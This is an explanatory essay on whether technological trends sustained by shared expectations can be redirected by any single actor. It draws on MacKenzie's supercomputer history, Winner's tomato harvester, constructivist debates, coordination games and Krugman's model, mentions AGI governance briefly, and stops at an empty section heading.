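# Why a socially sustained technological trend can still escape every actor's control

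## What does it mean to say that a technological trend is socially sustained?

A technological trajectory is a persistent pattern of change in a technology, such as the rise in computer speed from one generation of machines to the next. Such a trend is socially sustained if it persists partly because people expect it to and then invest, design and compete accordingly. Many sociologists of technology explain faster computing this way. They deny that such trends are facts of nature, although some are so regular and long-lasting that engineers put numbers on them and plan around those numbers, and they can look natural to an outsider. Calling a trend socially sustained doesn't settle whether anyone could stop or redirect it, a question that bears on the current debate over whether companies and states could slow the development of artificial intelligence.

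### The "natural trajectory"

The idea of a technological trajectory came out of a dispute in economics. The dominant neoclassical school assumes that a firm chooses the most profitable option. A firm cannot do this with untried technologies, because nobody knows what each would cost or earn. Economists who followed Herbert Simon therefore described firms as working by rules of thumb. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found such rules in the American supercomputer industry. Builders seem to have priced a machine at about three times what it cost to make, and Cray Research set its research budget at 15 per cent of revenue.

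A rule like Cray's determines how much a firm spends on research, but not what the research is for. *In search of useful theory of innovation* (Nelson and Winter, 1977) filled that gap with the idea of a "natural trajectory". The two economists' reasoning, spelled out in a later book, is that each search starts where the last one succeeded. A company that has found a good drug looks for a similar and possibly better one. An aircraft designer varies a few elements of the last successful aeroplane to fix problems that it still has or that its design avoided by compromise. When this happens often enough, the changes line up in one direction, even if nobody planned it.

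Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, elaborated the idea. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, had used the word "paradigm" for the shared models that scientists in a field use to decide which problems are worth solving and how to approach them. Dosi extended the word to technology. A technological paradigm defines the important variables and the trade-offs among them. Progress is an improvement in those trade-offs, and a trajectory is the path the improvements follow. Dosi pictured the trajectory as a cylinder in a space with one dimension for each technical or economic variable. Economic pressures can shift the path inside the cylinder, while the paradigm fixes the walls. Once an industry has selected and established a path, Dosi wrote, the path shows "a momentum of its own".

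MacKenzie accepts that the patterns are real but objects to how these economists describe them, partly because the word "natural" is ambiguous. It can mean what people do as a matter of course, which is how Nelson and Winter incline to use it. It can also mean what nature produces, and the metaphor of a trajectory encourages readers to take it that way. Someone who throws a stone chooses its direction, and physical forces then determine its course. By analogy, people would only need to choose a technology's path at the outset, and technical forces would carry it from there.

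Some of Dosi's sentences support that reading, but others count against it. In a 1984 book, Dosi denied that engineers alone determine trajectories, and pointed to the search for profit, the interests of existing firms, government bodies and social conflict. MacKenzie suspects that this passage is only about how an industry first settles on a paradigm. If he is right, he and Dosi agree that social forces help determine which path an industry takes, and disagree only about what keeps it on that path afterwards.

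MacKenzie writes that a persistent pattern of change has momentum, "but never momentum of its own". *Momentum*, an explanation of the term as students of technology use it, says that large technical systems tend to keep to their early direction because the first choices shape the organisation's culture, its members stop exploring alternatives, and changing course becomes expensive. All of these causes depend on what people do, neglect to do or would have to pay for. MacKenzie adds belief, which earlier writers on trajectories had left undeveloped. A trajectory is in part a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people act on the prediction and so help to make it come true.

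### How a forecast shaped a supercomputer

MacKenzie's main example is the supercomputer, the fastest class of machine of its time, which weapons laboratories, code breakers and weather bureaus bought for their heaviest calculations. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the business seem to have broadly agreed on how quickly these machines would improve. A typical estimate was a factor of ten every five years, or about 58 per cent a year. Designers used the agreed rate to work out how fast a new machine would have to be to compete with the next machines from rival firms.

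Neil Lincoln, who designed a supercomputer called the ETA 10, described the procedure to MacKenzie in an interview. Lincoln began by deciding that the machine must be ten times as fast as its predecessor, the Cyber 205. An expert on microchips then advised that better chips would probably make the basic components about four times as fast. That left a shortfall, since

10 = 4 × 2.5,

and Lincoln looked for the remaining factor of 2.5 in parallel processing, which means dividing a calculation among several processors that work at the same time. Three processors might seem enough. The design had eight, because speed does not rise in proportion to the number of processors.

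Lincoln started with the target and worked back to the hardware, so the number of processors in the machine depended on a shared belief about the rate of progress. Any machine that reached such a target would then give the next designer another reason to trust that rate.

The forecast led designers to do more than they might have otherwise. Where they could, they gained speed by using faster components and left the machine's architecture alone, since this was less risky and kept new machines compatible with old ones. They turned to parallel processing when faster chips alone would not provide the expected gain. If designers had not had a fixed gain to meet, one in Lincoln's position could have settled for a fourfold improvement and a simpler machine.

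The expected rate of speed increase also kept designers from simply building the fastest supercomputer possible. MacKenzie attributes this restraint to risk and cost. People in the industry agreed that a more ambitious target made technical failure more likely and the machine more expensive. They also assumed that customers, though rich, would pay only so much, and few machines cost more than $20 million. Designers who ignored these limits would face objections from managers and financiers. At Cray Research, the chairman, John Rollwagen, cancelled an ambitious project led by the designer Steve Chen because it seemed likely to produce an unduly expensive machine. Chen left and continued with funding from IBM, though with no certainty that IBM would ever sell the result. Everyone involved used the expected rate to judge how much ambition was realistic, so a proposal could be rejected for exceeding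 it as well as for falling short.

The detailed evidence for this example comes from one designer's recollection. MacKenzie had not been able to interview Seymour Cray, the most famous designer in the field, or the designers of the Japanese machines, and says only that the evidence suggests similar reasoning elsewhere in mainstream supercomputing. The claim does not cover machines built from very large numbers of processors or the smaller "minisupercomputers". Supercomputer designers also could not have produced the fourfold gain in chip speed by believing in it. Lincoln took that figure from a specialist in another technology, and it depended on work that chipmakers had not yet done.

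The rule seems to have weakened later, once the boundaries between these kinds of machine blurred and the defence market for traditional supercomputers declined. This is roughly what we would expect if the rule had depended on a fairly small group of builders and buyers who watched one another, but the fall in demand might have slowed the machines' development regardless of what anyone believed.

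### Trajectories as institutions

MacKenzie also describes a technological trajectory as an institution in the sociological sense, which covers money, marriage and law as well as organisations. An institution is a pattern of conduct that persists with the help of routines, interests and the belief that it will continue. MacKenzie takes the idea from the Edinburgh sociologist Barry Barnes, who argued that self-fulfilling prophecy underlies every social institution.

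David Bloor, in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (2016), explains Barnes's model with a coin. A metal disc is a coin because people regard it, treat it and refer to it as one. Somebody who accepts it in payment relies on other people to accept it later, and those people rely on others in turn. Each person responds to something real outside themselves, the conduct of everybody else, but the system as a whole rests only on that conduct. Bloor readily accepts that this account is circular, because the circle is what the model describes. The circle also has serious practical consequences, since a person with nothing that others will accept as money may go without food.

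A self-fulfilling belief need not be foolish, nor its outcome bad. Barnes was correcting the view of the American sociologist Robert Merton, who treated self-fulfilling prophecies as a kind of social illness by which false beliefs come true. Merton made the idea famous with the case of a bank run, in which depositors believe a bank to be unsound, withdraw their money and so ruin it. Bloor points out that a sound bank also stays sound partly because its depositors believe in it. Likewise, Lincoln was not making a mistake in expecting rivals to aim for a tenfold gain.

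On this reading, people in the industry had built an expected rate of improvement in supercomputers into their calculations. They used it to set design targets and to judge which projects deserved money. They came to have a stake in the improvement continuing, and after a while they took it for granted. MacKenzie allows that institutions often become "natural" in the sense that they go without saying, but this doesn't mean they correspond to anything in nature.

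The comparison with money is imperfect, because a disc needs no new physical property to become a coin, whereas a computer has to run faster before anyone can sell it as a faster computer. Bloor takes a closer comparison from Kuhn. Before John Dalton published his atomic theory, chemists who measured the weights in which substances combine got complicated and inconsistent results. Afterwards they used the theory to decide how to adjust their instruments and refine their methods, and the measurements began to agree. Kuhn called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in physical science. Dalton's theory guided the chemists' work, but the chemicals still had to behave in a way that let the work succeed. Forecasts of computer speed seem to have guided designers in much the same way.

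### Trends that participants may not want

MacKenzie argues that a trend can be socially sustained without being popular. Everyone in supercomputing agreed that faster machines were better, but the mechanisation of manual work, the main counterexample, went ahead without such agreement. Nelson and Winter analysed mechanisation as a natural trajectory, yet it seemed neither natural nor desirable to many who lived through it. Workers feared for their jobs and skills, and some managers disliked the upheaval, expense and uncertainty. A powerful argument for going ahead was the assumption that other firms and other countries would mechanise, and that a firm that didn't would go out of business. A manager who accepts that argument may buy the machines without wanting them, and the purchase gives managers elsewhere more reason to make the same assumption.

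MacKenzie states this argument briefly and in general terms, and fear of rivals was not the only motive for mechanizing. In a survey of American engineers that Michael Piore published in 1968, almost all distrusted hourly labour and admitted that they tended to replace it with machinery when they had the discretion. One said that if the figures narrowly favoured labour, "I would mechanize anyway". So both reluctant and enthusiastic participants could sustain the same trend.

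MacKenzie's historical study *Inventing Accuracy* rejects the idea that missile accuracy was a natural or inevitable consequence of technological change. People who thought more accurate nuclear missiles were dangerous, because they might make a first strike attractive, often felt unable to oppose them. They assumed that the improvement was inevitable and that no arms control agreement could stop it. MacKenzie argues that their failure to resist helped make the improvement possible.

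In such cases, a belief about what other people will do sustains the trend. Many people can hold that belief while wishing it weren't true, so a survey of what participants want would be a poor guide to what they keep doing.

### The limits of the claim

MacKenzie qualifies the argument in several ways. Many confident predictions about technology turn out false. In the 1960s people widely expected airliners to keep getting faster, as they had for decades, but the expectation did not make it happen. Physical constraints partly determine which patterns can become institutionalized, and engineers cannot make a design work by agreeing on it if physics rules it out. MacKenzie also sympathises with the thinking behind the phrase "natural trajectory". The economists who coined it were reacting against the view that markets can mould technology freely, and MacKenzie agrees that technology "cannot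 be shaped at will, whether by markets or by societies".

The main complaint against the phrase is that it discourages people from asking why a trend persists. Economists and sociologists, for instance, had written at length about the effects of cheap microchips but almost nothing about what kept Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) going.

Given these limits, calling a trend socially sustained means only that expectations, routines and interests are among its causes, so it would falter if people stopped expecting it and working towards it, even where the materials would have allowed it to continue. Such a trend can also fail because the materials give out while everybody still believes in it. The term leaves open how much belief contributes in any particular case, and the supercomputer evidence does not quantify this.

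### Equilibrium

Conduct of this kind can hold steady because it is what economists call an equilibrium, a situation in which no actor gains by changing its own conduct alone. Driving on the left in Britain is an example. Drivers don't have to think the left is better than the right, or even to have thought about it. Each keeps left because the others do, and anyone who switched sides alone would risk a head-on collision.

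Railway gauge, the distance between the two rails of a track, is a technological example of the same thing. Companies that share a gauge can run trains over one another's lines, which saves money and improves service. For that reason, according to *Path Dependence*, new railways have nearly always adopted the gauge of the established lines they connect to, even when their engineers favoured a different one. Existing railways are reluctant to convert unless their neighbours convert too. An arrangement can therefore be an equilibrium even when many of the people inside it think another would be better.

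In an equilibrium, the actors' behaviour holds steady, even if the technology keeps changing. If they keep aiming for a tenfold gain every five years, the machines get faster while the equilibrium persists. MacKenzie does not describe supercomputing in these terms, but the description fits fairly well. While the rest of the industry held to the expected rate, a builder who aimed far below it could expect an uncompetitive machine, and one who aimed far above it ran into the problems of cost and risk that ended Chen's project at Cray.

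However, not every institution is an equilibrium, because habits can outlast the reasons for them. If the figures really did favour labour over machinery, the firm whose engineer mechanised anyway could have gained by dropping the habit, whatever its rivals did.

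## Why does it not follow that the trend can be redirected?

If a trend persists partly because people expect it to and act on the expectation, it seems that people could also turn it in another direction. The reasoning has three steps:

1. People sustain the trend by what they expect and do.
2. What people sustain by their conduct, they can change by changing their conduct.
3. So people can redirect the trend.

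The second step is faulty because "they" can mean everyone together or each person separately. All the drivers in Britain could move to the right-hand side together, but one driver who switched alone would not change the custom. The conclusion therefore follows only if "they" means everyone together. People who draw it often want it to apply to individual actors, since they are asking what a particular company or government could do.

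A small calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose ten firms pursue a trend, which will continue as long as at least three of them do. Eight firms would then have to leave the trend, by stopping or slowing down, before it ended. In general, if *n* firms take part and the trend needs *k* of them, ending it takes

*n* − *k* + 1

departures. A single departure is enough only if *k* equals *n*, which means that the trend needs every firm it has. So what is true of all the firms is sometimes true of one, but somebody has to show that this one's contribution is indispensable.

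### Contingency and control

The word "can" in the conclusion covers three claims. The weakest is that the trend is contingent, meaning that it could have been otherwise. A stronger claim is that some group has joint control now, meaning that it could change the outcome if its members acted together. The strongest is that a given actor has unilateral control, meaning that it could change the outcome by itself, without losses it can't bear, while the others carry on as before.

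If one company could turn a trend alone, then any group that includes the company could turn it too, and its continuation isn't inevitable. The reverse inferences don't hold. Early railway engineers could have settled on a different gauge, but a company building a new line today cannot change the gauge of the network it joins. All the companies on that network could convert together, but we can't infer from this how hard it would be to get them to agree.

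Descriptions of social construction tend not to separate these claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction*, the core motivation of research on social construction, if it has one, is to show that things "are or were under our control". But something that was once under our control may not be now, and "our" could mean everyone or someone in particular.

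Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, distinguishes three theses. People who call a thing socially constructed tend to hold that it need not have existed, or need not be as it is. Very often they add that it is quite bad, and that we would be much better off if we abolished or radically changed it. Hacking points out that accepting the first thesis doesn't commit anyone to the other two. Nor does any of the three imply that someone has the power to make the change, since even the last only compares the world as it is with a better one. The opponents of accurate missiles in MacKenzie's history could have accepted all three theses even if no single opponent was able to stop the improvement in accuracy.

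One of Hacking's examples shows that something can be contingent and still be fixed for the person who faces it. In Canada, legislators, social workers, lawyers and activists helped to produce the classification "woman refugee", and they could have drawn it differently. But a woman who has fled to Canada needs the classification in order to stay, and may be deported without it. She therefore learns which characteristics she has to establish, and the classification's history does not help her when she applies to stay.

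Hacking also observes that people argue that something is socially constructed only when it appears inevitable. Nobody writes a book to show that the Federal Reserve or the British monarchy is a social construct, because nobody doubts it. And nobody supposes that a bank's customer can alter the Federal Reserve just because people set it up. People seem to be tempted by this bad inference mainly when they are surprised to learn that something is a human product.

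Some philosophers go further and treat social construction as a source of stability. Mallon's *The Construction of Human Kinds* has a chapter on how constructed categories become stable. As Tsou summarises the account in *Social Construction, HPC Kinds, and the Projectability of Human Categories*, a social role can hold a cluster of properties together, and social mechanisms then stabilise and entrench the category. On this view, these social processes let people make reliable predictions about some members of a category from what they learn about others.

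Tsou objects that Mallon's analysis obscures the difference between predictions that hold for a while and predictions that are robust. The same distinction applies to trends. The supercomputer industry's expected rate of improvement was steady enough for designers to plan around, but it seems to have weakened later. A trend can be stable for years without being permanent, and it can end even if no one had the power to end it.

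### Two ways of lacking unilateral control

An actor may lack unilateral control because abandoning a trend would do it too much harm, or because its leaving would change nothing. Both happened, or easily could have, with the mechanical tomato harvester. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) uses the harvester to show how a machine can redistribute wealth and power. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s, and bred harder, less tasty tomatoes to withstand it. The machine cut harvesting costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but its price of more than $50,000 made sense only for large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, while total production rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated thirty-two thousand jobs in the industry.

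A small grower who kept picking by hand lacked control in both ways. The grower's costs stayed higher than the large farms' costs, and one farm in four thousand could hardly affect how the state harvested its tomatoes. Many small growers also could not afford the machine, so joining the trend was no safer for them than staying out of it.

By contrast, an agricultural scientist who disliked the project could perhaps have moved to another crop with little personal sacrifice. But the move would have been useless if colleagues then finished the harvester.

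In the remaining case, leaving would stop the trend but ruin the actor who left. This requires an actor whom nobody can replace. Suppose only one company makes a component that every gain in computer speed depends on, and it sells nothing else. If it stopped developing better versions, computers would stop getting faster, but customers would have no reason to buy again and the company would fail. Even then, leaving might not stop the trend for long, because a rival could hire the failed company's engineers and resume the work.

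These cases need different remedies. A government that paid the component maker's losses might let it stop. Paying the scientist to move to another crop would achieve nothing unless somebody also persuaded their colleagues to stop. The small grower would need both kinds of help.

Winner does not think anyone planned this outcome. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, found that the developers had no wish to concentrate the industry. Winner describes an ongoing process in which scientific knowledge, invention and profit reinforced one another, after public agricultural research had for decades tended to favour large firms. Some growers, and some of the institutions around them, had more power than others, though. Farmworkers' lawyers sued the university and asked a court to stop it from spending tax money on such projects. The university replied that accepting the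 charges would mean giving up all research with any possible practical use. A court order against a major developer might have achieved what no grower could, although private engineers might have carried on without the university.

### Freedom in the details

The political scientist Allan Dafoe included this kind of resistance in a 2015 argument about technological determinism, the family of views that give technology a large role in driving history. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Dafoe restated the argument, saying that history is not just the sum of everyone's efforts. Dafoe said that when somebody pushes, the rest of the system may push back with equal, weaker or stronger force, and sometimes it amplifies the push.

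This makes ineffectiveness a matter of degree. Let *s* be the share of the effort behind a trend that one actor withdraws, and *r* the fraction of it that others replace. The trend then loses

*s*(1 − *r*)

of its effort. If a firm that does a fifth of the work stops, and its rivals make up three quarters of the loss, total effort falls by 0.2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.05, or 5 per cent. If the rivals replace everything, *r* is 1 and nothing changes. If the departure encourages them to do more than replace it, *r* is above 1 and the trend speeds up.

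Dafoe asked how to reconcile two views of technology. Up close, people with different ideas and interests make all the decisions. Over the long run, patterns appear that nobody seems to have chosen and that many people did not want. Dafoe gives the example of farming, where the evidence suggests that health and welfare fell for the median person over the long period between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

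Scholars had already noticed that the two pictures come from different kinds of study. In a 1988 essay, the historian Thomas Misa reviewed ten years of writing on technology by philosophers, historians and sociologists. Business historians stressed technology's power to shape the modern firm, while labour historians described workers who blunted, altered or rejected the machines their managers introduced. Misa's main finding was that only scholars working on a large scale gave technology a causal role in history, and he thought that those working on a small scale could not.

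Dafoe argues that different patterns emerge at different scales, and he thinks it unfair to say that the large-scale scholars were simply too far from the evidence to see the people involved. He compares these scholars to an observer who notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. Scientists who study how wind and falling rocks make waves would be wrong to dismiss the pattern merely because the observer can't explain it, but they would be right to ask for an explanation. Dafoe's own explanation for the large patterns in history is military and economic competition.

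The analogy is limited because the Moon would pull on the sea whatever the water did, whereas a social pattern consists of what people do. A traffic jam is a closer comparison. Each driver chooses when to set out, which road to take and when to change lanes. Together these choices can produce a jam that no driver chose, and when one driver turns off the road, the next car fills the space.

Neil Lincoln's work on the ETA 10 followed the same pattern. Lincoln could decide how to reach the target, but he took the target from the industry's shared expectation. He made choices throughout the design, and the speeds of successive supercomputers still rose fairly regularly.

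Misa's finding does not show which large patterns are beyond control. If small-scale studies could not have detected a causal role for technology, their failure to find one is weak evidence against it. Large-scale studies can miss moments when people had a real alternative, because a smooth curve can hide them. In *Findings follow framings*, Misa treats the contradiction between the two kinds of study as a problem to solve, and asks how we can identify the nature of technological change if the scale of the study affects the answer.

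Someone who cannot stop a trend may still influence whom it harms, because choices about a technology's details can matter a great deal. Winner distinguishes the decision whether to adopt a technology at all from later decisions about its features. Adding electronic sorters to the basic tomato harvester, for example, changed its effect on the balance of wealth and power in California agriculture.

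### Winner and the missing structures

Winner also criticises "the social determination of technology", the idea that only the social system around a technology matters. He regards it as a needed corrective to naive determinism. Taken literally, however, it implies that technical things do not matter, and that a scholar who has found the power-holders behind a machine has explained everything important about it.

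The road overpasses on Long Island, New York, are Winner's best-known example. Relying on a biography by Robert Caro, Winner reports that the planner Robert Moses had about two hundred of them built too low for buses, partly to keep poor and black people away from a public beach. Dafoe repeats the story only as an allegation. Whatever Moses intended, somebody chose the height of the bridges. They stay that height after the planner has gone, and discovering the motive does not make them cheaper to rebuild.

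Klein and Kleinman (2002) raise a related complaint about power in *The Social Construction of Technology*, which examines the approach of that name. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker founded the approach with studies of artefacts such as the early bicycle. In these studies, groups with different ideas of what an artefact is for negotiate its design, and they could have agreed on a different one. Klein and Kleinman follow Winner in objecting that the approach implicitly treats the groups as equals and assumes that every relevant group is present. Some groups may be unable to join the negotiation, while others hold patents they can defend in court, as the Edison Company could with electric lighting.

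Klein and Kleinman define structures as the formal and informal rules that give some actors more resources and options than others. They acknowledge that these structures "are themselves social constructs", but hold that actors at any given time face them as "external and constraining". Both claims can be true because a firm that has to operate under a rule this year may be unable to change it, even though people made the rule over many years. The people who sustain a trend therefore have unequal power to redirect it. Some may be close to unilateral control, while others have no influence at all.

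### The constructivist reply

A constructivist can accept all this and still argue that exposing contingency is important. Dotson (2015) makes a strong case for this in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, which treats determinism as a habit of thought with political effects. If citizens believe that technology develops by its own logic, they see their task as adapting to it and find it hard even to imagine steering it deliberately. The belief also shields the people in charge from criticism, because they can present their decisions as the outcome of a process that nobody directs.

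Some of these excuses are false, and finding out which takes detailed history. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines in a Chicago foundry at an estimated cost of $500,000. Winner, drawing on the historian Robert Ozanne, reports that the machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. McCormick wanted to get rid of the skilled workers who had organized a union, and he abandoned the machines after three years, when the union was gone. If he had claimed that competition left him no choice, the foundry's figures would have been enough to refute it. A claim to lack unilateral control is a factual claim, and the close-up studies that constructivists favour are often the best way to test it.

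Such studies can also show who gains when a trend looks inevitable. Dotson cites research by the historian Hamilton on the word "agribusiness", which people in the mid-twentieth-century United States used to justify government support for highly centralised, industrial farming. The word made this kind of farming look like the next stage of development, which helped move policy towards corporate subsidies. Advocates of smaller-scale farming still have to contend with the result. Dotson describes a vicious circle in which governments that merely adapt their citizens to technology let it govern, which makes determinism look true.

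The most important part of the reply is that people must recognize a trend as contingent before they will try to control it jointly. If they take it for a fact of nature, they have no reason to look for others who would abandon it with them, or to propose a rule that would bind everyone.

The reply also applies to actors who are helpless on their own. A firm may truthfully say that its rivals would carry on if it stopped, but that does not excuse it for opposing a rule that would stop them all.

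### Where the argument bites

Constructivists can accept that a socially sustained trend may be beyond any single actor's control. Their reply requires the trend to be contingent and joint control to be possible, and the argument about unilateral control rules out neither. That argument also gives them grounds to reject the opposite mistake of assuming that if no single actor can change a trend, nothing can.

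The argument does count against a stronger claim, that people who recognise a trend as their own product are therefore free to redirect it. But it is hard to find constructivists who say this, and the claim seems to be less a doctrine than an impression given by phrases like "under our control". When the interviewer at 80,000 Hours suggested to Dafoe that constructivists had come close to saying that people always have a choice, he partly agreed, but said that the two sides had rarely debated each other directly and that constructivists were asking different questions with tools suited to them. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* distinguishes strong and mild versions of constructivism, and also actor-network theory, so an objection to one may not apply to the others. Bijker wrote that within the shared outlook of a group of designers "not everything is possible anymore",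 and MacKenzie denies that societies can shape technology at will.

Dafoe applies the point to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. Critics object that describing AGI as certain denies citizens the chance to imagine something else. Dafoe answers that people who want to shape history should not work from "a naive model of what's possible", and should put their effort where the structure will not cancel it. At the time of the interview, Dafoe directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies developing such systems, so a reader of Dotson would ask who benefits from this answer. But Dafoe had worked on the argument as a doctoral student in the early 2010s, years before taking that job. The answer should in any case be judged on its merits, and in it Dafoe advises people to look for leverage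 without claiming that AGI is inevitable.

Dotson treats belief as one barrier to democratic control, alongside social, material and political ones, and warns scholars not to assume that citizens are determinists merely because they haven't read the right case studies. Constructivists weaken their position if they instead expect to redirect a trend mainly by showing that it is contingent. Determinist beliefs last partly because everyday experience seems to confirm them. A manager who declined to mechanise and then lost the firm's customers has learned something true about what one firm can do, but could easily conclude, wrongly, that nobody could have done anything.

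## How do shared expectations hold a trend in place?

A trend can constrain people before anyone has bought the technology. A new field may start with no products, only statements about what the technology will do, and companies and governments may still come to feel that they have to take part. Once rivals have bought machines, a manager who declines to mechanise may also lose customers to them.

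### From promise to requirement

Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist of technology, studied such statements in a doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993). Van Lente traced expectations through a research project at the chemicals company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. The thesis's central claim is that promises turn into requirements. Van Lente later developed the idea with Arie Rip, and their account has four steps.

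Shared expectations start with somebody making a promise about a technology. Membranes, for example, are thin barriers that let some substances through and hold others back. Hospitals use them to clean blood, and water companies use them to take salt out of seawater. Those businesses have little to do with each other, but the term "membrane technology" let people present both as early examples of one technology with a large future. Joly explains in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that, to attract money, a promise has to offer a solution to a problem that people already recognise, and the more urgent the problem, the more attractive the promise. It also has to be credible, which depends partly on the record and connections of whoever makes it. Without support from specialists in the field, it is unlikely to survive opposition.

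Other people then decide how to respond to the promise. A chemicals company that hears it can start a project, wait, or dismiss the idea. Doing nothing is now a decision that the company may have to explain, for example when a director asks why a competitor has a membrane group and the company doesn't.

As more people join in, their positions form a shared agenda. To divide up the work, laboratories have to agree on which problems need solving, and public funders can write those problems into their programmes. In the membrane case, Van Lente describes a social world that emerged around the promise of a possible future technology. Researchers could build careers in that world while much of the technology was still only hoped for.

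Finally, the agenda becomes a requirement. Once a problem is on the agreed list, somebody has to solve it, and a laboratory that ignores it seems to be falling behind. The people who made the original promise also lose some freedom, because their sponsors now expect them to deliver. Van Lente writes that statements of expectation "protect and even demand" activities. AKZO is an example of the protection, because expectations there shaped the research agenda and shielded the project.

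Joly quotes a speech that turned a promise into an obligation. At a conference in December 2004, the US Commerce Department official responsible for technology listed what nanotechnology might do, from feeding the hungry to enabling the blind to see, and then asked how a choice to halt could be "anything other than unethical". Most of these benefits were still speculative, but a listener who accepted the list would have had to justify any delay.

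These histories cover promises that caught on, but many promises don't. Joly notes that the failure of gene therapy led both social scientists and the US Food and Drug Administration to look critically at the promise of biotechnology as a whole. The four steps explain how a promise can bind people, but we can't use them to predict which promises will. Someone who studied only the successful fields would overestimate how strongly promises bind people.

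### True forecasts and missing error signals

King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a self-fulfilling forecast makes it difficult for people who organise their work around it to learn whether it was a good one.

King and Mertens's main illustration is an imaginary city where software predicts which areas will have the most crime. A bug has made the predictions essentially random, but nobody knows this. One police captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas. They record more crime there because more of them are looking, so the predictions seem accurate. Another captain uses the predictions only to rotate officers through the supposedly difficult areas, without changing how many patrol each one. This captain notices that the predictions are wrong and starts looking for the fault. The first captain sees no error because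 the extra patrols made the predictions appear true, and may come to trust the software more and use it more widely. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop.

An industry that sets its targets by a forecast is in a similar position. When a supercomputer designer aimed for a tenfold gain and reached it, the result seemed to confirm the forecast, but it could not show whether the builders would have made more money if they had all aimed for a fivefold gain. Testing that would have required a comparison group of firms working without the forecast, which competitors in a single market can rarely provide.

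Unlike the captain whose officers found more crime by looking harder, an industry finds out when its forecast is too ambitious for the materials. But it doesn't learn whether a slower pace would have suited its members better.

King and Mertens also argue that a fully informed group cannot deliberately enact a self-fulfilling prediction. If everyone accepts a "prediction" only because acting on it will make it true, it has become a step towards shaping the outcome rather than a prediction. That seems right about the meaning of "prediction", but a company that understands the process still has to deal with rivals and suppliers who will act on the forecast.

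### Ten firms that can go fast or slow

Economists would call that company's problem a coordination game, in which each actor's best choice is to do what enough others do, so more than one equilibrium exists. Suppose ten firms each choose whether to develop a technology fast or slowly. A fast firm gets 10 whatever the others do, while a slow firm gets 2 for each other firm that is also slow. For example, the firms might be able to save on research and test their products properly if they all released new models less often, but any firm that did so alone would lose its customers.

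If *m* of the other nine firms are slow, going slow pays more when

2*m* > 10,

so at least six of the nine have to be slow.

| Other firms going slow | Payoff from going slow | Payoff from going fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 10 |
| 9 | 18 | 10 |

When all ten firms are fast, each gets 10, and a firm that slowed down alone would get nothing. When all ten are slow, each gets 18, and a firm that sped up alone would drop to 10. Both situations are equilibria, and although every firm prefers the slow one, none can bring it about alone.

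A firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. If it thinks each rival will go slow with probability *p*, it expects 9*p* slow rivals and a payoff of 18*p* from going slow too. This is more than the 10 it would get from going fast only if *p* is above 5/9 (about 56 per cent). If it thinks each rival is equally likely to go fast or slow, it expects a payoff of only 9 from going slow, so it goes fast. If all ten firms reason this way, they all go fast, and each then sees that the other nine did the same, which makes its caution look justified.

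### When beliefs alone can move a group

In this game the firms choose once, simultaneously and at no cost, so their expectations of each other determine the outcome. If all ten expect the others to go slow, they go slow, whatever they did last year. Real companies have to move people and money, which is expensive to do quickly. In *History vs. Expectations*, Krugman (1989) used a model of workers choosing between two industries to study how much expectations still matter when change is costly.

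One industry pays a fixed wage of 1. In the other, each worker produces more when more people work there, so the wage rises with employment:

wage = 1 + *β*(*L* − *L*\*)

Here *L* is the number of workers in that industry, *L*\* is the number at which the two industries pay the same, and *β* measures how strongly each worker's pay depends on how many others work there. The economy can end up with everyone in this industry or nobody in it. Workers can move between the two, but moving faster costs more. The parameter *γ* measures how easily they move, and the interest rate, *r*, determines how heavily they discount the future.

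Someone thinking of moving cares about future pay as well as today's. Let *q* be the present value of all the future differences in pay between the industries. Then

d*L*/d*t* = *γq*

d*q*/d*t* = *rq* − *β*(*L* − *L*\*)

In the upper equation, people move into the industry faster when a place there is worth more. In the lower equation, a place is an asset whose extra pay and rise in value must together yield a return equal to the interest rate. Future pay depends on where other workers go, which depends on what they expect, so expectations could be self-fulfilling.

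Whether it can depends on the solution, which contains the term

√(*r*² − 4*βγ*)

If *r*² is greater than 4*βγ*, the economy moves steadily towards whichever industry had the advantage at the start, so history decides the outcome. If *r*² is less than 4*βγ*, history still decides, except within a range of starting points around *L*\* that Krugman calls the overlap. There the economy could go either way, and workers who all expect one outcome will produce it.

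Beliefs stop deciding the outcome if people discount the future heavily, if each person's return hardly depends on what others do, or if adjustment is slow. When adjustment is slow, pay will stay near its present level for a long time whatever anyone expects, so people follow present pay. In Krugman's numerical example, the strength of interdependence *β* is 1 and the discount rate *r* is 0.1. The overlap, the range of starting positions from which beliefs decide the outcome, disappears when the speed of adjustment *γ* falls to 0.0025 and covers every starting position when *γ* is high enough.

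Suppose all ten firms start out fast and adjust slowly, with only one changing over each year. The firm that goes first earns nothing in its first year, 2 in its second, and so on up to 18 from the tenth year on. Compared with staying fast, it is 30 behind after five years and doesn't come out ahead until the twelfth. If it discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, going first is still better than staying fast for good, provided it is certain that the others will follow on schedule. At 20 per cent, going first is worse even with that certainty. The seventh firm to change gains from its first year. According to *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, early movers often lose out in this way even when people share reasons to change.

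Krugman describes the model as very simple and fairly special, though he expects similar results for the choice of a technology. The model assumes many small actors who foresee the consequences of one another's choices. It is useful here mainly because it shows that a self-fulfilling trend can be hard to talk people out of. Even when everyone's future income depends on what everyone else does, a general change of mind may not turn the trend if the group starts too far from the point where beliefs matter.

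### Coordination failure in the laboratory

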